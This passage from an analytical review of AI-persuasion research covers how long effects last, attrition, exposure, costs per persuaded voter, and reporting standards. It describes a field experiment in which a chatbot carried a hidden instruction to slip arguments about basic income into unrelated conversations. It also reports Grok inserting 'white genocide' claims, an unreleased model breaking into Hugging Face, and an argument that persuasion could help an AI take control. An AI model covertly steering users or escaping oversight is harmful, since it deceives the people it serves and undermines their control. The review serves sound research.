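For vote choice, the two methods give very different results. The slope suggests that 63 per cent of the change in voting for Trump persisted, but the difference between the groups had fallen from 2.2 percentage points to 0.04. The difference in voting for Harris had barely changed, from 3.1 points to 3.0. Both later estimates have a margin of error of about 2.5 points, which is too large to conclude that pro-Harris persuasion lasts and pro-Trump persuasion doesn't.

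Vargiu and Nai cite the remaining third as evidence against the criticism that the original shifts were volatile and inconsequential. That criticism is harder to dismiss if the best estimate of the remaining effect is less than a point and the true effect might be zero. The follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues is better evidence that some political persuasion lasts for a month.

### How uncertain is a persistence of 60 per cent?

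Even a direct comparison can leave persistence very uncertain. In July 2026, before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues randomly gave 4,423 users of their chatbot platform one of two versions. When social media came up, one version argued that it benefits mental health and the other gave a balanced account. The researchers paid participants to discuss the subject. While the test was running, people with the one-sided version were 0.168 SD more favourable to social media (standard error 0.037). Three weeks later they were 0.101 SD more favourable (standard error 0.040). Persistence was therefore

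0.101 / 0.168 = 0.60

To see which other values fit the data, pick a possible persistence R and check whether 0.101 − 0.168R is close enough to zero for chance to explain the gap. The standard error of that gap is

√(0.040² + 0.037²R² − 2R × 0.00076)

The last term is needed because many of the same people answered both surveys, so an unusual group in the first would still be somewhat unusual in the second. The value 0.00076 comes from the standard error of the change between the surveys, which Velez and colleagues give as 0.038: (0.040² + 0.037² − 0.038²) / 2 = 0.00076.

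If nothing had faded, R would be 1 and the gap would be −0.067. If four-fifths of the effect had faded, R would be 0.2 and the gap would be 0.067. Both gaps are 1.8 standard errors from zero, which is less than 1.96, so the data can't rule out either value of R. Testing every value of R this way gives a 95 per cent interval of about 17 to 106 per cent for the share of the effect that remained. Although both effects were statistically significant, their ratio gives little information about how fast the effect was fading.

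The team kept asking the same questions for another six weeks. The figures below use a slightly different standard deviation, which makes the first effect 0.173.

| Weeks after the first measurement | Effect (SD) | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.173 | |
| 3 | 0.101 | 58% |
| 5 | 0.062 | 36% |
| 6 | 0.067 | 39% |
| 7 | 0.083 | 48% |
| 8 | 0.060 | 35% |
| 9 | 0.027 | 16% |

The effect was significant after three and seven weeks but not after five, six, eight or nine. A team that ran only one follow-up could have reported either a lasting effect or none, depending on the week it chose. The effect declined by 0.145 SD over the nine weeks, with a standard error of 0.039, so most of the original effect had very probably gone by then.

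Velez and colleagues hadn't preregistered this test, and only 52 to 66 per cent of participants answered each survey. Response rates were almost the same in both groups, so dropouts are less likely to have seriously distorted the result.

### Who comes back

People who enjoyed a conversation or found it convincing may be more willing to answer another survey, which can make the effect seem to last longer than it does. Suppose an AI moves half of its audience by 20 points and the other half not at all, and those who moved lose half of that change within a month. The average effect falls from 10 points to 5, so persistence is 50 per cent. If 90 per cent of those who moved return but only 50 per cent of the others do, the average among those who return is 6.4 points. Dividing that by the original 10 gives an apparent persistence of 64 per cent.

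Researchers can instead divide by the immediate effect among the people who returned. In this example, that effect was 12.9 points, and 6.4 divided by 12.9 gives the correct 50 per cent. But the correction won't work if people who drop out lose their new opinions faster than people who stay. Walter's disguised follow-up on Ukraine, for instance, couldn't show whether the missing 30 per cent had lost their new views faster than the people who returned.

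*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* reports that 16 per cent of participants had dropped out after a month. When Lin and colleagues assumed that all of these people had returned to their original views, the slope fell from 0.34 to 0.25. The same assumption would cut Sheen's 18-week estimate almost in half, because 45 per cent of that sample had dropped out.

### Which effects get a follow-up

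Researchers often follow up only the version of an AI that did best, which can make persuasion seem to fade faster than it does. Suppose ten versions each have a true effect of 5 points, and each estimate has a standard error of 2. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 8 points on average, with the extra 3 points due to chance. If none of that chance error recurs in the follow-up, the measured effect will then be about 5 points, and only 62 per cent of the effect will seem to have persisted, although nothing has faded.

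Skipping follow-ups when the first results are disappointing causes a different problem. Velez and colleagues had registered a second outcome survey, four weeks after the first, but cancelled it because the effect of covert persuasion was so small. As a result, nobody knows how much of the 0.36 SD effect of the open conversation would have lasted. The study also couldn't detect a sleeper effect, one that appears only after a delay. If other teams make the same choice, published estimates of persistence will come mostly from topics on which AI is unusually persuasive at first.

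### What people hear in between

An opinion is likely to last longer if nobody argues against it. Few of Sheen's participants are likely to have met a campaign against kidney sales in the following weeks. But a voter who has just warmed to a candidate will probably see the opponent's advertisements and may also talk to the opponent's chatbot. A second conversation can undo the effect of the first within minutes, as it did for the participant whom GPT-4o had convinced that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft.

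In ordinary follow-up studies, participants hear only the opposing messages they happen to encounter before the later survey, which may be very few. To measure how well an effect withstands opposition, researchers would have to randomly assign some participants to hear the other side before that survey.

### Do AI effects outlast advertising?

Several of the AI effects lasted longer than the effect of the Texas advertisements. The advertising effect was gone about a week after the campaign stopped, while more than a third of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month and the effect on conspiracy beliefs lasted at least two months.

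Persuasion without AI can also have lasting effects. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) tested five opinion articles and found shifts of about half a point on a seven-point scale that lasted at least a month. A newspaper article can't reply to its reader, so lasting change doesn't require a conversation. It may depend more on giving people reasons and information they can remember, which a short advertisement has little time to do.

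The setting may also matter. Like the AI studies, the op-ed study was a survey experiment in which researchers gave people something to read. The Texas poll measured opinion across whole media markets during a campaign, including among people who had missed the advertisements or heard the other side. The US election experiment is the AI study most comparable to the Texas poll, since it also took place during a campaign, and its lasting effect was small and uncertain.

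The subject probably explains some of the difference too. Someone who finds out that the evidence for a conspiracy theory was fabricated has learned a fact, and may never again hear a good argument for the theory. In the social media test, the one-sided chatbot reduced agreement that scientists consider social media harmful by 0.19 SD, and more than half of that change remained eight weeks later. The chatbot also made people slightly more likely to say that social media does more good than harm, but that change had vanished by then. These results come from only two questions in a test that wasn't preregistered, but they suggest that what people learn from an AI may outlast the opinion they form from it.

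## Do the effects appear outside the study?

AI's influence on a population depends on how many people would talk to it without being paid and how much each conversation persuades them. Those people may also be easier or harder to persuade than paid participants.

### An old gap

Velez and colleagues point out that experiments on persuasion have long found larger effects than appear in the real world. In *Reconciling conflicting results derived from experimental and survey studies of attitude change* (1959), the psychologist Carl Hovland tried to explain why. Experiments often changed the opinions of a third to a half of their audience, while surveys of ordinary media use found few people who had changed their minds. He attributed this partly to experiments having a captive audience, whereas people elsewhere mostly choose messages they already agree with.

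Jason Barabas and Jennifer Jerit (2010), in *Are survey experiments externally valid?*, compared survey experiments about Medicare and immigration with real government announcements on the same subjects. The survey experiments changed people's knowledge and attitudes, but the announcements had no detectable effect on the public as a whole. The announcements did affect people who had come across the same facts in the news, but less than the experiments affected their participants, so low exposure explained only part of the gap.

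Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) analysed 49 field experiments in *The minimal persuasive effects of campaign contact in general elections* and concluded that the best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Campaigns that contacted voters months ahead sometimes persuaded them, but the effect faded before election day. A chatbot that persuades survey respondents as well as a campaign advertisement does may therefore be matching something that has very little effect in practice.

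### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues built exposure into their assessment of AI persuasion by estimating the cost of each persuaded voter:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person / share of those reached who are persuaded

In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, both the chatbot and the teacher's video still raised support for cheaper college tuition by about 5 percentage points after five weeks. The researchers asked 17 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect would remain if people saw it as a YouTube advertisement they couldn't skip. Twelve replied, with answers from 1 to 60 per cent and a median of 14. The researchers used the lowest answer, which cut the effect to 0.05 points, or one persuaded voter per 2,000 views. At $50 per 1,000 views, each persuaded voter costs $100.

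For the chatbot, they tried three ways of finding people to talk to it and assumed that it would persuade 5 in every 100.

| How people were recruited | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 payment for talking | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a website for paid survey participants | $2.39 | $48 |

Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports that the journal version of the paper gives almost the same range, $48 to $75. Simon cites it to argue that AI has made persuasion "dirt cheap", at least in theory.

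The comparison with advertising is much less reliable than it looks from these figures, because it assumes that the video loses 99 per cent of its effect outside the survey and the chatbot loses none. The researchers acknowledge this imbalance. The next table applies the same loss to both, using the unpaid Meta advertisement for the chatbot.

| Share of the survey effect that survives | Video advertisement | Chatbot |
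|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $74 |
| 14% | $7 | $526 |
| 1% | $100 | $7,360 |

The published comparison is between the $100 in the bottom row and the $74 in the top row. Some difference in treatment is reasonable, since a person typing replies to a chatbot is probably paying more attention than one waiting for a YouTube video to start. But if the experts' median is right for advertisements, the chatbot costs about ten times as much per voter even if it loses none of its effect.

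Reaching enough people is the other difficulty. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, only 73 (about 0.9 per cent) sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 57,000 votes if the chatbot persuaded 5 per cent of those who sent at least two messages. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked to all of them would gain about 5,500 votes at the same rate of persuasion.

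In the later experiment by Chen and colleagues, chatbots were about 1.5 times as persuasive as a short campaign video. If better models brought an improvement of that size, the $74 would fall to about $49, but 99 in 100 people would still ignore the invitation to chat.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez and colleagues measured exposure and persuasion together. They built a chatbot platform with web search, file uploads and voice conversations to resemble the commercial products people already used. In early summer 2026, they emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled.

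For the first four weeks, participants encountered no persuasion about the policy under study. They earned money for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. Those who already used another AI could bring over a summary of their preferences, so that the new chatbot had some information about them from the start. Average trust in the platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

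The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups for eight weeks:

- **Covert persuasion (1,422 people):** the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions.
- **Control (1,106 people):** the chatbot had no such instruction.
- **Open persuasion (632 people):** the chatbot had no such instruction either, but in the final survey these participants had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

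The hidden instruction allowed the chatbot to mention basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where the subject came up naturally. Someone asking about job losses might read that basic income was one idea for dealing with them. All participants earned $4 for every week in which they had at least ten conversations. In the final survey, the covert and control groups chatted about autumn instead of basic income.

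The researchers had expected basic income to come up with nearly everyone in the covert group, but after five weeks it had done so with only a third. They then gave all three groups a daily economics story and a set of suggested questions about money, which created more openings for the subject. By the end, 60 per cent of the covert group had had at least one conversation that mentioned basic income. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks. Even with the additions, the subject came up in only about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations.

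| Effect | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Index of three questions | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same, on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Hypothetical vote on a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

One conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument. Both estimates come from the same pool of voters, who had used the same platform and answered the same questions, so the difference can't be due to one study having recruited more persuadable people. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment also showed no detectable effect of covert persuasion and no sign that one was building up.

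### Why rarity isn't the whole explanation

The 0.034 SD is an average over everyone in the covert group, including people who never met the argument. To estimate the effect on those who did, Velez and colleagues divided it by the increase in exposure. They didn't use the 60 per cent, because that counts any mention of basic income, even one in which the chatbot hedged. They counted people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. Among those who answered the final survey, being in the covert group raised that share by 51 percentage points:

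0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

The researchers estimate 0.068, calculated from unrounded figures. If 51 people in 100 moved by 0.068 SD and the other 49 didn't move, the average for all 100 would be about 0.034. The estimate assumes that the hidden instruction influenced people only through conversations in which the chatbot took the instructed side. If the hedged mentions also changed some minds, 0.068 is too high. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from zero to 0.136.

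If limited exposure had been the only obstacle, the 51% of people reached should have moved by about 0.36 SD, like those in the open conversation. The whole group would then have moved by an average of 0.51 × 0.36, or 0.18 SD, more than five times the actual result. Limited exposure therefore accounts for a factor of about two in the tenfold gap. The remaining factor of about five arises because the covert argument had less effect on the people who read it.

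One likely reason is length. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 per open conversation, and earlier research suggests that long conversations full of information persuade best. In the covert conversations, these sentences also appeared in the middle of an answer about something else.

Timing probably matters too. People in the open group answered the questions right after the conversation, while someone in the covert group might have read the argument a month earlier. Among participants who had a suitable conversation within 24 hours of the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the open effect, though these participants weren't randomly selected.

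Demand effects could have inflated the open result, because that chatbot's aim was obvious. But even if they accounted for a third of that result, the remaining 0.24 SD would be about seven times the covert effect.

The researchers also checked whether more exposure meant more persuasion. They used each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how often the chatbot would have an opportunity to persuade them. In the covert group, the third with the most predicted opportunities averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but the effect was no larger in the top third. Velez and colleagues take this as a sign that the message had little effect on the people who received it.

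That may be right, but this check was very unlikely to show otherwise. When the researchers grouped people by the number of earlier conversations with an opening, the share who met the argument rose from 39 per cent in the lowest third to 63 per cent in the highest. If meeting it moves a person by 0.068 SD, the expected difference between those thirds is 0.24 × 0.068, or 0.016 SD. That is too small to detect, since the standard error for the entire experiment was 0.018.

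The experiment also changed several things at once. The open argument was longer, more forceful and more recent than the covert one, and it was part of a survey. A fourth group could have separated these influences if the ordinary platform had argued openly and at length whenever participants raised basic income themselves. In an earlier test on social media, the team paid people to discuss basic income on the platform and found an effect of 0.168 SD, between the other two results. This suggests that the platform did not prevent persuasion once people were discussing the subject.

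### Who moved and who noticed

Covert persuasion moved opponents of basic income by 0.057 SD and supporters by 0.022 SD. Opponents' greater exposure to the covert argument is a more likely explanation than greater open-mindedness, since the open conversation moved supporters more (0.42 SD) than opponents (0.22 SD). It was easier for the chatbot to slip in a case for basic income than a case against it, so people assigned to the favourable version had 3.0 conversations that mentioned basic income, compared with 1.8 for the others. The strength of people's earlier views made no clear difference to the covert effect.

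Some participants noticed something unusual. Compared with the control group, the covert group rated the platform 0.13 SD higher on trying to persuade them and 0.12 SD higher on bias. They were also 0.11 SD less willing both to recommend it and to keep using it. These differences are small and only just statistically significant after correction for the number of questions. By comparison, the open conversation raised the rating for trying to persuade by 1.55 SD.

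Velez and colleagues argue that a company trying to steer its users would hurt its business. The evidence for that is mixed. Participants' stated trust in the platform didn't fall, and the experiment detected no drop in the number of messages they sent. But the researchers were paying participants to keep using the platform, so few had reason to leave. They had also told everyone at the start that they might see persuasive information, which may have made participants more suspicious than ordinary customers.

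More forceful attempts to persuade people through a chatbot would be more likely to be detected. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatment, and news outlets soon reported it. Outsiders could also detect a subtler campaign by sending a chatbot the same questions every week and looking for changes in its answers.

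Some of the researchers' choices raise the estimate and others lower it. They picked a policy on which few people have firm views, paid participants to chat and added features that steered them towards economics, all of which should have made persuasion easier than in ordinary use. But the instruction to the model was deliberately mild, and four weeks is a short time to get to know a chatbot. A company could also train a model to be persuasive, rather than just instructing it, or favour certain sources in its web searches. The estimate of 0.034 SD comes from one restrained attempt, so it isn't an upper limit on what a determined company could do.

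Even in this field experiment, fewer than one in 1,000 invited voters enrolled, and those who did were more Democratic and more politically engaged than voters in general.

### How often elections come up

A chatbot has its best opportunity to persuade when a user raises politics first. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last week of September 2026, about six weeks before the midterm elections. Elections or voting came up in about 0.51 per cent of them, and users asked for a recommendation on how to vote in about 0.01 per cent. Politics, public policy and social issues, broadly defined, accounted for 5.75 per cent.

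Of the 202,521 conversations on the researchers' own platform, 1,501 (0.7 per cent) concerned the midterms. Immigration came up in 0.3 per cent and abortion in 0.04 per cent. Everyday questions about money and work were more common, at 4.5 per cent, which is partly why the team chose basic income.

These are shares of conversations, and the share of people is larger. Suppose someone has ten conversations a week for eight weeks, and each has a 0.51 per cent chance of touching on elections. The chance of at least one such conversation is

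1 − 0.9949<sup>80</sup> ≈ 0.34

About a third of users would then discuss the election with a chatbot in those two months. The real share is probably lower, because a few politically engaged people are likely to have many of these conversations while most people have none. Politically engaged people also tend to have the firmest opinions. The same calculation for voting recommendations gives less than 1 per cent of users.

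### The missing effects

Tadepalli argues that we don't yet see the influence we might expect if AI can out-argue champion debaters, as Hackenburg and colleagues found. In Tadepalli's view, even an AI that can out-debate people can't make them listen.

His most relevant evidence comes from the 2026 midterms, in which a few campaigns used chatbots to canvass voters by text message. One campaign reported that only 1.7 per cent of the people it targeted replied. Suppose the chatbot moved those who replied by 13 points on a 100-point scale, as the AI did in the contest with debaters and canvassers. The average shift among everyone it texted would be 0.017 × 13, or about 0.2 points. Even a highly persuasive chatbot could therefore do almost nothing for a campaign when so few people reply.

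Tadepalli adds that between 10 and 20 per cent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. He presents this as disappointing, but an hour is a demanding test, since the conversations in most experiments lasted only 7 to 14 minutes. The low reply rate supports his case much more strongly.

Tadepalli's argument from the election results is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90 per cent of it on the Republican side, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. He reasons that effective AI persuasion should have produced a late swing to the Republicans. But nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements. Any voters won over before the final polls would already have been counted in them, and a four-point polling error could hide a much smaller effect in either direction. These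 were also advertisements made with AI, so their effect is weak evidence about conversations with chatbots.

Foreign influence operations provide another test. In OpenAI's first report on operations that used ChatGPT, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. This is good evidence that easily produced text doesn't attract an audience by itself. However, the report dates from 2024 and covers only operations that OpenAI caught, and those it missed may have been better run.

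Linch gives more weight to an overall impression of AI's limited influence in the world than to the experiments, and places its persuasive ability somewhere between that of a typical person and a typical professional. Much of the apparent conflict between this estimate and the contest with the debaters comes from how Linch defines persuasion. The definition includes capturing attention, building relationships and shaping what a whole society talks about, so an AI that nobody listens to counts as a poor persuader. Simon treats attention as a separate obstacle and calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Someone could accept all the experimental results and agree with both Linch and Simon.

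Some objections to the sceptics are reasonable. People are using chatbots more, and in more parts of their daily lives, so opportunities for persuasion will probably grow. The reply rate to unsolicited texts is also weak evidence about an assistant that someone already consults every day. The field experiment is better evidence, and the difficulty there was finding a natural moment to bring up politics.

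Small effects can also matter. Suppose a million people vote in a referendum, a fifth of them use a biased chatbot, and it shifts 1 per cent of those users from one side to the other. That moves 2,000 votes and changes the gap between the sides by 4,000, or 0.4 percentage points. Results that close are unusual, but they do occur. A 1 per cent shift is a generous assumption, though, because the field experiment's estimate of 1 percentage point was compatible with no effect, and Velez and colleagues expect less movement in a prominent election.

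A shift of 0.4 points would also be almost impossible to detect in election results, since polling errors are often several times larger. The lack of visible influence is therefore good evidence that AI hasn't been swinging elections by 10 points, but very weak evidence against effects of a fraction of a point. AISI, the UK institute behind several of the largest experiments, lists recent reports of extremist groups using AI to expand recruitment and of state-linked workers using it to create false identities and get hired by Western companies. It cautions that these cases don't show how effective the AI was.

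The hiring cases require much less exposure than an election campaign, which has to reach a large share of the electorate. A fraudulent applicant needs to convince only one employer, who has already agreed to an interview. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch argues that AI's influence could soon exceed what any human can manage and might help an AI system take control from people. Whether or not that forecast is right, low reply rates among voters offer little reassurance about a persuader that can choose its target and needs to succeed only once.

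## What standards should evidence of AI persuasion meet?

The evidence a demonstration needs depends on what its organisers claim. Someone can report that a chatbot once seemed to change a friend's mind without doing a one-month follow-up, but forecasting an election from that anecdote would be reckless. The table lists a proposed minimum standard of evidence for each of the four common claims about AI persuasion.

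| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| AI can change someone's mind | Disclosure of how the organisers chose the case, which model they used, its full instructions, complete transcripts and every failed attempt |
| AI moves people on average | Random assignment, a control group, enough participants to detect an effect of the expected size, and preregistration |
| AI is more persuasive than a human or an advertisement | The evidence for an average effect, plus a motivated rival and published terms for the contest |
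| AI changes a society | The evidence for an average effect, plus observed behaviour, a follow-up and measured exposure |

A demonstration meant only to show that AI persuasion is possible does not need a control group, but its organisers should report the failed attempts, because one success in two attempts is far more impressive than one in 200. They should also publish the AI's instructions, since they may have told it what the participant already thought, or told it to lie. Even if they disclose all of this, the demonstration makes the claim plausible but not certain.

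A claim that AI is more persuasive than people should state how long each side had, how much it could write, what preparation it received and what it stood to gain, because these conditions can change the result. Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AI's lead over coached debaters vanished when it had to write short messages slowly.

The behavioural requirement applies only to claims about votes, money or other actions.

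### What existing guidelines cover

Random assignment, control groups, adequate power and preregistration are standard advice for experiments on any subject. Grading by claim and the requirements for disclosing failures and for a motivated rival are new proposals. The exposure requirement has support from Velez and colleagues, who conclude from their field experiment that future evaluations should measure how often people encounter persuasive content in ordinary use.

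The most useful existing guideline is CONSORT 2025, the latest version of a medical standard for reporting randomised trials. According to ECRIN's *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025), a summary from a European clinical research network, it consists of a 30-item checklist and a diagram of what happened to the participants. New items cover data sharing, funding and conflicts of interest, which matter when AI companies test their own products.

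Several items in Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 editable checklist*, suit persuasion studies well:

- Researchers report how many people they assigned to each group, how many received the intended treatment and how many they analysed, with reasons for any losses. A producer who did this couldn't quietly drop the participants who made dull television.
- They give the dates of recruitment and follow-up. These are especially important for chatbots, because a company can change a model without changing its name.
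- They explain why a trial ended or stopped, if relevant. Velez and colleagues did this when they cancelled their second outcome survey.
- They describe the treatment as participants actually received it. In the field experiment, this meant reporting that 40 per cent of the covert group never encountered a mention of basic income.

The checklist also recommends that researchers report both absolute and relative effects for yes-or-no outcomes. For example, if an AI raises the share of people who sign a petition from 1 to 2 per cent, the result can be described as twice as many signatures (the relative effect) or one more signature per 100 people (the absolute effect).

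CONSORT is a guide to reporting, so following it doesn't ensure that a study is well designed. The Dispatches producers could have reported every item on its checklist accurately and still had only 25 participants. Researchers testing chatbots should also publish the exact model version, the instructions it was given and, where privacy allows, the conversations.

### How the main studies score

In the next table, "yes" under "Sample" means a study had enough people, issues and persuaders for its main claim. "Yes" under "Participants" means the participants resembled the people the conclusion is about. The other columns show whether the study made a fair comparison, guarded against demand effects, observed actions, took a later measurement and estimated how many people the persuasion would reach.

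| Study | Sample | Participants | Comparison | Demand checks | Behaviour | Durability | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatches, 2024 | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Project Debater, 2019 | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Reddit test | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Lin and colleagues | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 77,000-person study | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
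| Hackenburg and colleagues, contest with experts | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Velez and colleagues | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |

These scores involve judgement, and a few are debatable. Dispatches gets partial credit for pushing its two groups in opposite directions and for hiding its purpose. Project Debater fails every test partly because IBM wasn't trying to run a persuasion experiment.

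The Reddit test does best on demand effects because users didn't know they were in an experiment, but it fails on comparison because it had no randomly assigned human persuaders. Awarding a delta is a real but small public act.

The academic experiments have gaps too. Lin and colleagues had no neutral group in their election experiments and recorded only stated votes. Both studies by Hackenburg and colleagues guaranteed that participants would be exposed to the persuasion. They partly meet the standard on demand effects because they compared several persuaders that probably put similar pressure on people to agree. The contest with experts measured behaviour only in its fundraising study, where the sums were small.

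Only Velez and colleagues measured exposure properly, but they studied one policy, and their main effect was barely detectable. The vote they measured was hypothetical, and they did no follow-up for the open conversation.

Adding up the scores would be a mistake because the columns matter for different claims. The 77,000-person study tested what makes a chatbot persuasive, which didn't require measuring exposure. That omission matters when someone cites the study's 10.6-point effect as a forecast of how chatbots will affect an election.

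### An honest broadcast experiment

A broadcaster could meet the standard for an average effect and still make a watchable programme. One possible design has five steps:

1. The producers publish their main question, sample size and analysis before recruiting anyone. They also publish the sentence the presenter will say for each possible result, including no effect.
2. They recruit 1,200 adults online, who each rate one of six policies among a set of unrelated questions. A computer randomly assigns 600 people to chat for ten minutes with an AI that argues for the policy, and 600 to chat with the same AI about cooking.
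3. Everyone rates the policy again and receives a £1 bonus. They can keep it or give some of it to a charity that campaigns for the policy.
4. A month later, a survey with a different name and appearance includes the same policy question.
5. After that survey closes, the producers draw 12 people at random from the persuasion group and film interviews with them.

The follow-up determines how many participants the study needs. If the conversation has an immediate effect of 0.36 SD, like the open conversation about basic income, 121 people per group would be enough to detect it. But if only 40 per cent remains after a month, roughly as in the GPT-4o follow-ups, the later effect is 0.144 SD. The sample-size formula then gives

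15.7 / 0.144² ≈ 757 people per group

Adjusting for people's original ratings reduces the required sample size. If those ratings correlate at 0.7 with the answers a month later, the study needs 757 × (1 − 0.7²), or about 386 people per group at the follow-up. If 70 per cent of participants return, it must start with 386 / 0.70, or about 552 per group. Starting with 600 leaves a small margin. If the correlation were only 0.5, the study would have to start with about 811 per group, so a small pilot to estimate the correlation would be worthwhile.

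With 600 people per group, the study would have at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting an 8-point difference in the share who donate. It could miss a smaller effect, and the presenter would have to say so. Each policy would have only about 100 people per group, too few to rank the six reliably, so the programme should announce only the average.

The experiment would be fairly cheap. Paying participants £3 for the first session, £1 for the follow-up and the £1 bonus would cost £5,640 if 840 people returned. The recruitment platform's fees and the cost of building the chatbot would be extra.

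#### The cost to the drama

Choosing the people shown on screen at random would make the demonstration less exciting. Suppose 25 per cent of the persuasion group switch to the AI's side, compared with 5 per cent of the cooking group. If 12 people from the persuasion group appeared on screen, on average three would have switched. The chance that more than half had switched would be only about 1 in 70.

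The producers would still have a 97 per cent chance of filming at least one person who had switched sides, but the presenter couldn't credit that particular switch to the AI. If 40 per cent of the AI's 20-point effect remained at the follow-up, about 13 per cent of the persuasion group, or one or two people out of 12, would hold the opposite view to the one they started with.

The programme would also lose the moment when someone changes their mind on camera. Filming the conversations would give participants an audience and a reason to perform, so the crew shouldn't arrive until the last survey is over. Participants could instead read aloud from their transcripts and explain what they had been thinking. Viewers could hear each person's original opinion and guess who had changed their mind, which would keep some suspense.

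Some of the people drawn would refuse to appear, so the producers should choose replacements in a random order fixed beforehand and tell viewers how many people refused. They would also have to accept the risk of a disappointing ending, because even if the numbers above are right, the follow-up would have about a one-in-six chance of missing statistical significance.

To claim that AI beats human persuaders, the programme would need another group of 600 people to chat with motivated humans. Ten-minute conversations would take 100 hours in total, which would cost £3,000 for debaters or £14,000 for canvassers at the rates paid in the contest with experts, excluding preparation and bonuses.

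To support a claim about society, the producers would need to estimate how many people would chat with the AI without being paid. They could show 10,000 people an invitation to chat and count how many accept. If 90 did, the rate would be 0.9 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.7 to 1.1 per cent. Multiplying the effect by that rate would give viewers a rough idea of what such a campaign could achieve, provided that people who accept are about as persuadable as paid participants.

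### How developers and governments measure persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* tracked persuasion as a main risk, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, and rated each on a scale from low to critical. Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) no longer tracks persuasion.

OpenAI also left persuasion off its new list of research categories, which covers possible severe risks that don't yet qualify for tracking. The company planned to rely on usage rules, investigations of misuse, and its Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out the removal of persuasion.

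OpenAI's decision is defensible. Persuasion may not cause the kind of sudden, severe harm the framework addresses, and the weak covert effect that Velez and colleagues found gives this view some support. But investigating misuse mostly reveals what people have already done with a model. It doesn't show, before a new model is released, how much more persuasive that model is. The ChangeMyView evaluation also measured this poorly.

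The framework is changing again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the rewrite on 18 August 2026, after two events. Its forthcoming Astra model neared the critical threshold for cyber capability, and another unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Neither event concerned persuasion. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework and linked to the company's April 2025 announcement.

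Google did the opposite and added "harmful manipulation" to its framework in September 2025. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines the critical level as a model being able to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, reasonably resulting in severe additional harm. Google measures additional harm against a world without generative AI, so the definition has a baseline. But Google calls the level exploratory, and the definition gives no number for how large a change counts as substantial.

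*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the human experiments behind Google DeepMind's assessments. In nine studies, 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India considered questions about public policy, finance or health. Some had at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro. In one version, researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

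The control group turned over information cards instead. The cards were also one-sided, so the experiments compare a persuasive AI with something like a slanted leaflet. That is a demanding comparison, though a neutral chat would have been a useful second control.

Participants rated their beliefs before and after, then faced two behavioural tasks, one asking for a commitment in principle and the other involving money. The AI changed both beliefs and behaviour in some settings, though results differed between topics and countries. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that it was least effective on health, where the researchers tested whether it could influence people's choice of dietary supplements. A company that tested only health questions could therefore have underestimated how persuasive its model was.

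Google DeepMind has released the materials other researchers need to run similar studies. King describes them as a toolkit for measuring manipulation "in the real world", but also cautions that behaviour in a controlled setting doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The caution is the better guide because these experiments can support a claim about average effects, while Google's critical level concerns large-scale harm, which also depends on exposure.

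Google still assesses manipulation in its newest models, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a section on the subject that includes independent external testing. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also lists harmful manipulation among the dangerous capabilities the company assesses. Leading developers disagree on whether persuasion belongs with cyberattacks and weapons in safety assessments.

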